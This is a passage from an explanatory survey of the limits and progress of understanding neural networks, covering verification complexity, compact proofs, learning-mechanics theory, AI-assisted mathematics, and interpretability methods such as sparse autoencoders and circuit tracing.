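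The theorem does support the weaker claim that a law would demand the impossible if it required a short and exact explanation of every possible system. Rao suggests that the European Union's AI Act may come close to this, but the phrase Rao quotes from it, "sufficient transparency", does not require zero error. Rao also advises regulators to state how much error they will tolerate, for which inputs and for what purpose. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem.

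### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Rice's theorem, from 1953, might seem to rule out a full understanding of AI systems. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem applies only to properties of a program's results, not to how the program runs. For example, Hemaspaandra and Rothe point out in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* that it is easy to decide whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. No general method can decide whether a program accepts at least one input.

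Rice's theorem concerns methods that have to work for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not rule out an answer for a particular function. For any one program the answer is yes or no, so a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gets it right, though it may be hard to find out which. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. A fixed network that takes a fixed number of inputs, each stored with a fixed number of digits, has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all.

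Researchers have proved similar theorems for neural networks by treating them as infinite in some respect. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends Rice's theorem to idealized networks that feed their results back into themselves. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves that no program can reverse-engineer every circuit, but assumes that the circuits have infinitely many states. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It proves that for some idealized transformers, no program can always decide whether some input produces a given result. A program can decide this for a class of transformers that use numbers of fixed width, as real computers do, though it may need a great deal of computation. Norton's warning about infinite limits applies here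 because the infinite system lacks a property that the finite one has.

### Why finite networks can still be too hard to check

A developer can't try all 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-piece messages to a chatbot, so checking its behavior on all of them would require a shortcut. Verification means deciding whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a forbidden range. For instance, a lender may want to know whether its network would ever reject an applicant with a high income and no debts.

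If the units compute max(0, …), each is either on or off for a given input. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network reduces to a set of linear formulas, and a standard method can quickly determine whether a forbidden output is possible. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that determining whether any input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. Such an input is easy to confirm once found, but no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repairs flaws in earlier proofs of NP-completeness and notes that all known algorithms for the problem scale badly to large networks.

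Restricting the shape of the network doesn't remove the difficulty. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks only four units wide. Rounding a network's numbers, as engineers do to save memory, can make the problem harder, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023).

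Rice's theorem has a partial counterpart for finite systems. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan, whose work Hemaspaandra and Rothe build on, studied Boolean circuits, which turn a fixed number of yes/no inputs into a yes/no output. They considered properties that depend only on how many combinations of inputs produce a "yes", such as whether any does. They proved that all but the trivial ones are hard to check. Checking a finite circuit for such a property is always possible, but would probably take too long.

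These results all concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to check. A network that has learned a simple procedure might be easy to check for someone who knows the procedure.

### Proofs that use an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 very small transformers, trained from different random starts to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights and 16.8 million possible inputs. On average the networks are right 99.92% of the time, so the rule "output the largest number" predicts their output on all but about 13,000 inputs. Rao's theorem allows this kind of explanation, which is far shorter than the weights but slightly wrong.

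The rule does not explain how the networks find the answer, but Gross and colleagues worked that out from the weights. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each item in the input contributes to the output. In these networks, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest dominates, and the network then copies whatever it attends to.

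They turned this account into 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy. Each strategy is a program that reads the weights and calculates a figure that the true accuracy cannot fall below. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The results for five of the strategies show what is lost when the proof is shorter.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
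|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up variable quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A crude approximation of the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 0.0003% |

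The true accuracy is the same in every row, and only the guarantee gets worse. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a tension between making the guarantee tight and keeping the proof short. Knowing the mechanism eases this tension. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues obtained better guarantees for networks that matched their simplified account more closely. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation without relying on whether it sounds plausible.

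The main obstacle was noise. Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network, and each simplification introduced a small error. These errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless it includes a reason why that can't happen. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 100, but it could be 10,000. In one case the provable limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could be reliable without having a short proof that it is. This seems a more serious limit than Rao's, because it could affect networks that follow a simple rule almost perfectly.

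### Attempts to go further

Two follow-ups extended the method to other arithmetic tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. It found that a layer earlier researchers had treated as a black box approximates an integral, with each unit supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. This made it possible to put an upper limit on the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of numbers.

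In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. A new explanation that drew on both guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. For the other 55%, the guaranteed accuracy was lower, even though there are only 14,400 possible inputs.

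As of August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still described such proofs as limited to small models. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) automated the search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, in small image classifiers. Their method guarantees that the circuit matches the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. Circuits found by ordinary sampling had no such guarantee, and tiny changes to the input could break the match. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention mechanisms across several layers, but only up to four, in an artificial transformer.

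*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies a language model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Somani proved that a circuit with three connections correctly chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Attempts to verify circuits found in the trained model had failed, so Somani had to simplify the model's arithmetic and replace some of its attention mechanisms with short readable programs. On a similar task with brackets, the circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". This is more encouraging for people who want to design explainable systems than for those who want to explain existing ones.

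In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated a guaranteed limit on how much a simpler stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 can differ from the original when someone replaces words in the input with synonyms. The guarantees were weaker for later layers. Retraining the stand-in for one layer lowered its limit by about 90%, so part of the gap was due to how researchers usually train stand-ins. Current verifiers can't follow the effect of a changed word through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately.

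Another response to the problem of noise is to seek a good estimate instead of a proof. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. Their method tracks the mean, variance and finer statistics of the units' outputs from layer to layer, and assumes that what it omits is small, which is usually true. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, with the greatest advantage for rare events, which samples tend to miss. These networks had random weights, so there was no learned procedure to explain. A method for trained networks would have to account for correlations among the weights that random networks lack.

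## Is a scientific theory of deep learning emerging?

Training makes a network's weights differ from random ones, so a theory of training might describe the difference. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is already forming. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. In their analogy, the weights are the objects and the slope of the loss is the force.

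They also argue that the main obstacle is complexity, not opacity. Researchers know the network's design, its data, its task and its learning rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step. They use "opacity" more narrowly than Stein and Raidl, who call training opaque even to someone with a complete record of it. The two papers largely agree on the facts but differ over whether the complexity hides simple regularities.

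*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher in the field, points out that physicists usually found special cases before the general law, whereas in deep learning the basic law is known from the start. That is an advantage, but knowing a rule exactly is not always enough to forecast far ahead, as the logistic map shows. The case for a theory therefore depends on the regularities researchers have found, which Simon and colleagues sort into five groups.

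### Networks that learn the strongest patterns first

Physicists often start with a system simple enough to solve exactly, such as a mass on a spring. A deep linear network is one such system for deep learning. It leaves out the function max(0, …), so it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. Its training is still complicated because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

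Suppose that the data contain a pattern of strength s, meaning that some combination of inputs goes with some combination of outputs, and that two layers handle it with one weight each, a and b. The network's estimate of the strength is u = ab, and the loss is (s − u)²/2. If the two weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, u grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the continuous-time version of the logistic map, but it is never chaotic. Its solution rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at s. If u starts at 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 4 by time 1.04, when it has learned less than 1% of a pattern of strength 1. It reaches the halfway point for the weaker pattern at time 3.45. A network with a single layer would reach the halfway point for both at almost the same time, so the stronger pattern is learned first because the network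 has more than one layer.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that the training of a deep linear network can split into separate equations of this kind, one for each pattern. They had to assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights line up with the patterns. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, although Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework covers these networks yet. The two-weight example weakens one argument for irreducible opacity, because its equation has an exact solution even though each weight's growth depends on the other, which is the feedback that Stein and Raidl describe. The quantity a² − b² also stays constant during training, and theorists have since derived similar conserved quantities for networks that do use max(0, …).

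### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by letting the number of molecules go to infinity. Theorists of deep learning similarly let a network's width, the number of units in each layer, go to infinity so that they can describe the units as a population rather than individually.

The result depends on how theorists take the limit of infinite width. Suppose a layer has n units with outputs of about 1, and the network divides their weighted sum by √n. Training can then raise the network's output by 1 by changing every weight by 1/√n. With 10,000 units, that change is only 0.01, compared with a typical starting weight of 1. As n approaches infinity, the change in each weight shrinks to zero, but the combined effect on the output does not. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The equations of training become linear, and theorists can accurately predict the error on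 new data. But the representations in the inner layers stay at their random starting values, so the network learns no features, and the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need.

If the network divides the sum by n instead, every weight has to change by about 1, and the inner layers change as well. This is called the rich regime. The same contrast appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 units learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

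Norton's warning about infinite limits applies here, since two ways of making a network infinitely wide lead to two different theories, and only one describes a network that learns features. Infinitely deep networks also have two limits, and it is not yet clear which matters more. Many theorists still believe that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather forecaster's grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that cannot be had in any other way. Imbue (2026), the company where Simon works, adds that infinite-width approximations are more meaningful now that layers are about 10,000 units wide.

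### Scaling laws

The third group consists of simple formulas that researchers found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's final loss to its size, its data and the computation spent on training. A common form for language models is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and researchers fit the other five numbers to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. If a = 0.34, doubling N multiplies the second term by 2^(−0.34), or 0.79, which cuts it by about 21%. Halving the term takes nearly eight times as many weights.

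The effect on the total is smaller. Suppose the three terms are 1.7, 0.3 and 0.2, so the loss is 2.2. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss to about 2.14. The loss of a language model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word-piece that came next, so the typical value of p rises from about 11.1% to 11.8%. A developer can use the formula to forecast this improvement before paying for the larger model, but not to forecast which words the larger model will predict better.

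According to Simon and colleagues, no framework reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings, though theorists have proposed that they reflect the number of ways in which the data vary, or the frequencies of the skills the data require. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize results without giving a causal mechanism. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were in the same position until Newton derived them from gravity. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* describes the exponents as a good test for a theory because each one depends on the data, the network's design and the training procedure.

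Theorists have got further with a law about the sharpness of the loss, which is how fast its slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest. If the loss is cw²/2 for a single weight w, the sharpness is c, and a training step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 15, the factor is −0.5 and w shrinks towards the minimum, but with c = 25 it is −1.5 and w swings ever more widely. The boundary is c = 2/η, which is 20 here. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when a typical network trains on its whole dataset at every step, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η and then stays there. Later work explained that training doesn't diverge because the swings push the weights towards regions where the loss is less sharp. It is still unclear why the sharpness climbs in realistic networks.

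### Learning rates that transfer

The step size, or learning rate, is one of many settings that a developer chooses before training. If it is too small, training wastes computation, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. Trying several values on a very large model would be extremely expensive, so developers would like to find the best value using a small model.

The small model's value may not work in a wider model because each training step changes more weights at once. Suppose a unit multiplies each of its inputs, all about 1, by a weight and adds up the results. The random starting weights partly cancel out, but the changes from training tend to go in the same direction and add up. If one step changes each of 100 weights by 0.001, the sum moves by 0.1. With 10,000 weights, it moves by 10. To keep the effect the same, the developer has to shrink the step by the same factor that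 the width grows.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for whole networks by finding which choices let features develop at infinite width without making training unstable. The rules are called µP, short for Maximal Update Parameterization. In an experiment with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under µP.

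This is the most useful result so far from the five groups. *Quick paper review*, a sceptical review on the forum LessWrong, calls it the notable exception in a field that has otherwise produced little of practical value, and adds that engineers could have found the rules by experiment or from a toy model. The second point seems less damaging than the first, because physicists hope to derive useful rules from simple models. But the derivation assumes infinite width and does not fully explain why the rules work as well as they do at the widths developers use.

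### Similar representations in different networks

Several experiments suggest that different networks solve their tasks in similar ways, so one theory might cover many of them. Image generators that turn random noise into pictures produced almost identical pictures from the same noise, even when their designs differed. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model performs, the more its internal representations resemble those of vision models.

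This is compatible with Duede's observation that retraining can change what every unit contributes. The two units described earlier output d + o and d − o, where d stands for "dog" and o for "outdoor scene". In a second network, one unit might output d and the other o. No unit in the first network matches a unit in the second, but photographs that are close together in one are also close together in the other, because all the distances differ by the same factor. Researchers often compare networks by looking at such relationships instead of individual units.

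They have several ways of doing so, which don't always give the same result. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2026 showing that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity, and they list the choice of measure as an open problem. The result about image generators is less affected by this problem, since anyone can compare two pictures. But it concerns only what the networks produce, not how they produce it.

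### What the theory would leave out

Learning mechanics, if it succeeds, will predict the loss, the course of training, and statistics taken over many weights or examples. It will not explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer, or identify the goals and character a model has acquired. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They do not want the theory to describe everything, which they say would make it as useless as the full-scale map imagined by Carroll and Borges. They also expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and want its limits taught along with its results.

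*Quick paper review* objects that the paper's title overstates its scope, since learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned. The complaint is fair, though the paper states its narrower aim in its opening lines. The focus on average cases matters more in practice, because a theory could predict a chatbot's average loss perfectly without predicting whether some rare message would make it explain how to build a weapon. Simon and colleagues hope to provide foundations for AI safety, but their theory would probably help with questions like this only indirectly, for example by testing the assumptions that interpretability researchers make.

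Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less optimistic in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nguyen finds only a few frameworks that predict well beyond the conditions in which researchers developed them, and gives infinite-width theories and scaling laws as examples. By comparison, the theory of gravity explains both why an apple falls to the ground and why the Moon stays in orbit. Nguyen mentions the possibility that a theory of deep learning is emerging, but stresses that there is no general account of when an input differs so much from the training data that a network becomes unreliable.

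Many people have called deep learning alchemy, though medicine and neuroscience also rest on incomplete theories and aren't called that. Nguyen identifies two differences. The features networks learn are hard to interpret, and deep learning has no clear levels of explanation. A chemist usually knows whether a question is about atoms or molecules, but when a network behaves oddly, the cause may lie in single units, interactions between layers, the training procedure, the data or some mixture of these. Several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and researchers tend to propose them after observing it. Nguyen adds that there may be no short description that people can understand.

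If Nguyen is right about levels, the comparison with physics, biology and psychology describes what researchers hope for more than what they have achieved. The law of sharpness is some evidence against Nguyen's view, because it relates one coarse quantity to the learning rate without referring to individual weights. So far there are few such laws, and none connects the coarse quantities to a model's outputs.

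### Arguments against a theory

The most obvious objection is that capable people have spent decades looking for a theory without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent and that some phenomena, such as the growing similarity of representations, became visible only in large models. The field has also attracted physicists, neuroscientists and others, and most sciences took decades to mature. Imbue adds that developers now use similar training methods, which makes their models better objects of study. These are good reasons to discount the early failures, but they don't show that a theory is near. *Quick paper review* observes that learning mechanics has mostly derived facts that experimenters already knew. A few successful predictions of new facts would be much more persuasive.

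A second objection is that theorists understand only systems that are very primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models will take a long time, but they argue that partial theories, which each explain one component, can be useful before then. µP is evidence for this, but it is weaker evidence that the partial theories will eventually fit together. Zhao's survey presents deep learning theory as a set of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions, and an account of training in the lazy regime may leave out how features develop.

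Others think the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. In a 2016 experiment that supports their view, researchers gave training examples random labels, and ordinary networks learned them anyway. Such a network can do no better than chance on new examples, because random labels have no pattern that applies to them, while the same network trained on the true labels may do very well. The network's design and learning rule are the same in both cases, so explaining the difference requires some reference to the data.

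Simon and colleagues answer that both theories are necessary and belong to the same project. *Quick paper review* makes a similar point in the discussion below it, arguing that the learner must matter too because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. But *Thoughts on learning mechanics* reports no satisfying example of a theory of data so far. The closest it cites is the single-index model, in which the correct output depends on just one weighted sum of the inputs. A theorist can calculate how hard that sum is to discover, but human language is not so simple. The lack of a theory of data seems the most serious gap in the programme, since the scaling exponents and the similarity between networks may both come from the data.

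### Will AI understand itself first?

The last objection is that a theory exists, but AI will find it before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that AI working in isolation is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly, and that people who have to oversee AI will need a theory they can read. AI's record in mathematics has changed a great deal since they wrote this in April 2026.

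In October, OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, and that 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI can therefore work in isolation on many problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

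Questions about deep learning are often less settled. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *VALG* that a researcher who starts with a phenomenon may still have to decide which kind of data, network and measure of success would make a theorem both true and informative. They built a system of AI agents that revises the question along with the proof, and tried it on nine parts of open problems from a 2026 conference on learning theory. Two results answered the original question, and the other seven covered special cases, restricted methods or situations with extra assumptions.

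People and AI together have done better. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) settled whether networks with many layers can compute functions that networks with few layers cannot, even if the layers may be as wide as necessary. One hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can find the larger of two numbers, because max(x, y) = x + max(0, y − x). A knockout tournament of such comparisons finds the largest of 1,000 numbers in ten layers, and in 2021 Hertrich and others conjectured that no network could do it in fewer. The 2026 paper proves that two hidden layers are enough, both for this and for every other function that a network with max(0, …) can compute exactly. People devised the overall strategy for the paper's two proofs, AI models supplied several of the key steps, and one model translated the second proof into Lean with minimal help. The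 theorem doesn't establish how many units the two layers need or whether training would find the right weights, so it leaves the practical value of depth unexplained.

Other papers describe a similar division of labour. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) concerns a 2021 conjecture that remained unproved until August 2026, when the researchers asked an AI model to test it numerically and then to help with a proof. In *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026), people reduced a question about a precursor of today's training methods to an inequality, which an AI model then proved. The proof was almost as strong as the inequality allowed, so the human reduction was the weak step, and the researchers then gave AI models the whole problem.

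The second part of the reply has therefore held up so far, but is a less safe prediction than it was in April. AI has mostly answered questions that people had already asked, and much of the work in learning mechanics is deciding what to measure and what to leave out. People may not keep that role. *Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that run experiments on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and suggests that the first systematic understanding of this stage may come from agents rather than people.

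People need a theory of deep learning they can read, whether humans or AI systems discover it first. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports complaints from mathematicians that AI-generated proofs are hard to interpret, dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans". A theory of deep learning written this way might be correct and useful to the AI systems that found it without helping the people responsible for those systems understand them better.

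## How much of a language model has been explained from the inside?

A theory of training would not reveal what a particular network has learned, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the features and computations inside it that cause its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to the middle of 2026 and concludes that its methods explain only a fraction of what language models do. Researchers have no accepted way to measure that fraction. They have only narrower figures, each for one method and usually for a small model, which are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how the methods work.

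### Why single units are hard to interpret

An obvious first step is to note which inputs make each individual unit's output large. This sometimes works. Around 2015, Karpathy and others found units in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things.

The usual explanation for units that respond to several unrelated concepts is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features, such as concepts, than it has units, so features share units. Suppose that two units, whose outputs can be negative, represent three concepts. Dogs correspond to the outputs (1, 0), taxes to (−0.5, 0.87) and chess to (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. The first unit responds to all three, so it has no single meaning. A later unit can still measure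 how much a text concerns one concept by multiplying each output by the corresponding number for that concept and adding the products. For a text about dogs alone, this gives 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others, and the function max(0, …) turns the negative values into zero, so the measurement is exact. For a text about dogs and taxes, the outputs add up to (0.5, 0.87). The same calculation then gives 0.5 for dogs and 0.5 for taxes instead of 1 for each, so superposition works well only if few concepts occur at once.

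Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units don't prove it, because such units can also arise in a network that has enough units for every feature. For example, two units can represent "dog" (d) and "outdoor scene" (o) by outputting d + o and d − o.

### Replacing dense activity with a few features

If features correspond to directions and not to single units, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy the activity at one place in the model. The copy has to pass through a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time. If h is the list of numbers at that place in the model, the autoencoder calculates

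z = max(0, Vh + b)

ĥ = Wz

where V, b and W are numbers that training adjusts. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, each column of W is that feature's direction, and ĥ is the copy. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large amount of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the copy. The second part penalizes the use of features, and the researcher chooses λ to balance the two parts.

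The penalty is necessary because many combinations of features can give the same copy. In the example with three concepts, the activity (0.5, 0.87) results from strengths of 1 for dogs, 1 for taxes and 0 for chess. It also results from strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty favours the first combination because its strengths total 2 instead of 5.

But the penalty also distorts the copy. If the activity consists of a single feature with a strength of 1, the autoencoder minimizes (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the strength it assigns to the feature and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best value of z is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder assigns a strength of 0.9, even though it has found the right feature. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, often between 32 and 150, and setting the others to zero.

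Researchers use much larger autoencoders than this example. One for GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 24,576 possible features. On average, about 74 of them were active at each word that Ladner and Althoff tested. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages in which it is strongest and describes what they have in common, such as containing code that opens files.

A good label for a feature can still be unreliable. An autoencoder may contain a feature that seems to detect words beginning with "s" but stays inactive for "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the features may never activate. Barez and colleagues also report that when researchers train a second autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear.

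An autoencoder describes the model's activity at one point, but not how the model gets from there to the next point. Transcoders are meant to describe that step. A transformer has blocks of ordinary units between its attention mechanisms, and a transcoder learns to predict a block's output from its input. The equations are the same, except that h is now the block's input and ĥ approximates its output. A researcher can then describe what the block does using a few features that respond to the input and add something to the output.

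### From features to circuits

To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to find its circuit, the parts of the network responsible for it. One of the best understood circuits continues a repeated sequence. Given the text A B C A B, a language model will usually predict C. Researchers worked out how this happens in a small transformer with two layers that contain only attention. Each layer has several attention mechanisms, called heads, that run side by side. A head in the first layer copies information about each item to the position after it, so the position of C also carries the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer matches B to that information and makes C more likely as the next item. Larger models do something similar, but more parts are involved.

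Researchers first looked for circuits made of attention heads and blocks, most of which are too coarse to have a clear meaning. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built circuits from features. They replaced all the blocks in a model with transcoders whose features can write to every later layer. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one and to the predicted word. After a good deal of pruning, a person can read the resulting graph from the prompt to the answer.

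Ameisen and colleagues can do this calculation because they hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. The remaining computation is close to a set of weighted sums, so each feature's input can be split into separate contributions. The graph therefore shows how the model used the words it attended to, but not why it attended to them.

### The unexplained remainder

The transcoders never copy the blocks perfectly. For a single prompt, researchers can measure the error at each layer and add it back, which makes the surrogate model match the original exactly. These corrections remain unexplained, because they restore the right numbers without any interpretation of what those numbers mean.

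Without the corrections, the match is much worse. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the blocks in an 18-layer model with transcoders, its most likely next word agreed with the original's on only about half of the prompts. This is still far better than chance, since the vocabulary contains thousands of words, and the individual transcoders may be fairly good. If each layer independently preserved the prediction 96% of the time, 18 layers would preserve it 48% of the time. Errors in a real network aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly small losses can add up. The measurement dates from 2025 and covers a small model and short texts, and Barez and colleagues caution that researchers have hardly tested how well such surrogates match other models.

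According to the survey, a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The survey cites no study for this range, so it is better treated as experienced researchers' impression than as a measurement. It is even harder to say how often circuit tracing gives a satisfying account because, according to the survey, many papers present carefully chosen examples and may leave out failures.

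The problem is worse for larger models. Training the transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights took about 3,800 hours on a high-end AI chip. Because each feature can write to every later layer, doubling the number of layers from 18 to 36 makes the set of transcoders nearly four times as large. Most methods also explain only the choice of a single word-piece, while a plan or a deception may extend over a whole conversation.

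### Testing what a part does

Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the model's activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require. A probe would find these properties even though they make no difference to the output.

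Interventions give stronger evidence. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher can rerun the first prompt, replacing one part's activity with its activity from the second. If the model's score for "Paris" relative to "Rome" drops from 5 to 1, the part has an effect of 4 on this prompt. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if replacing its activity destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives replacing the activity of everything else. Barez and colleagues find that few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient, partly because models often have several routes to the same answer.

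Even a large effect can be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues compare the problem to experiments on zebra finches. When neuroscientists suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song is disrupted, but birds that lose the region permanently soon recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs connected regions. Similarly, after researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model partly make up for the loss, by an amount that depends on the input. The measured effect therefore combines what the head did with how the rest of the model responds to its removal.

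### Do features survive a change of wording?

If a feature stands for a meaning, it should stay active when someone rewords a sentence without changing what it means. Ladner and Althoff tested this on autoencoders and transcoders for five families of openly available models, the largest with 2.6 billion weights. They collected 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and chose the word in each with the most dictionary senses. Then they replaced one earlier word with a synonym, replaced all the important earlier words, or had a language model paraphrase the sentence around the chosen word. They compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word before and after each change.

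They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of 20 features that share 10 contain 30 different features in total, so they score 10/30, or 0.33. Scores range from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The figures below are averages over each model's layers.

| Model | Surrogate | Overlap after one synonym, at most | Overlap after a full paraphrase, at most |
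|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

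GPT-2's autoencoder did worst. It kept about 11 of the 20 features after one word was replaced with a synonym (a score of 0.37) and fewer than five after a paraphrase (0.13). GPT-2's transcoder kept about 18 and 14.

The table gives these figures as "at most" because they are worst cases. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activity for all the rewordings, drew a box around the results and had a program search the box for the point with the least overlap. The program may have missed a worse point, so the true minimum could be lower. But the box also contains points that no rewording produces. If two rewordings give the activities (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box also includes (0, 0) and (1, 1). A typical rewording probably preserves more features than the table shows, especially at a less ambiguous word.

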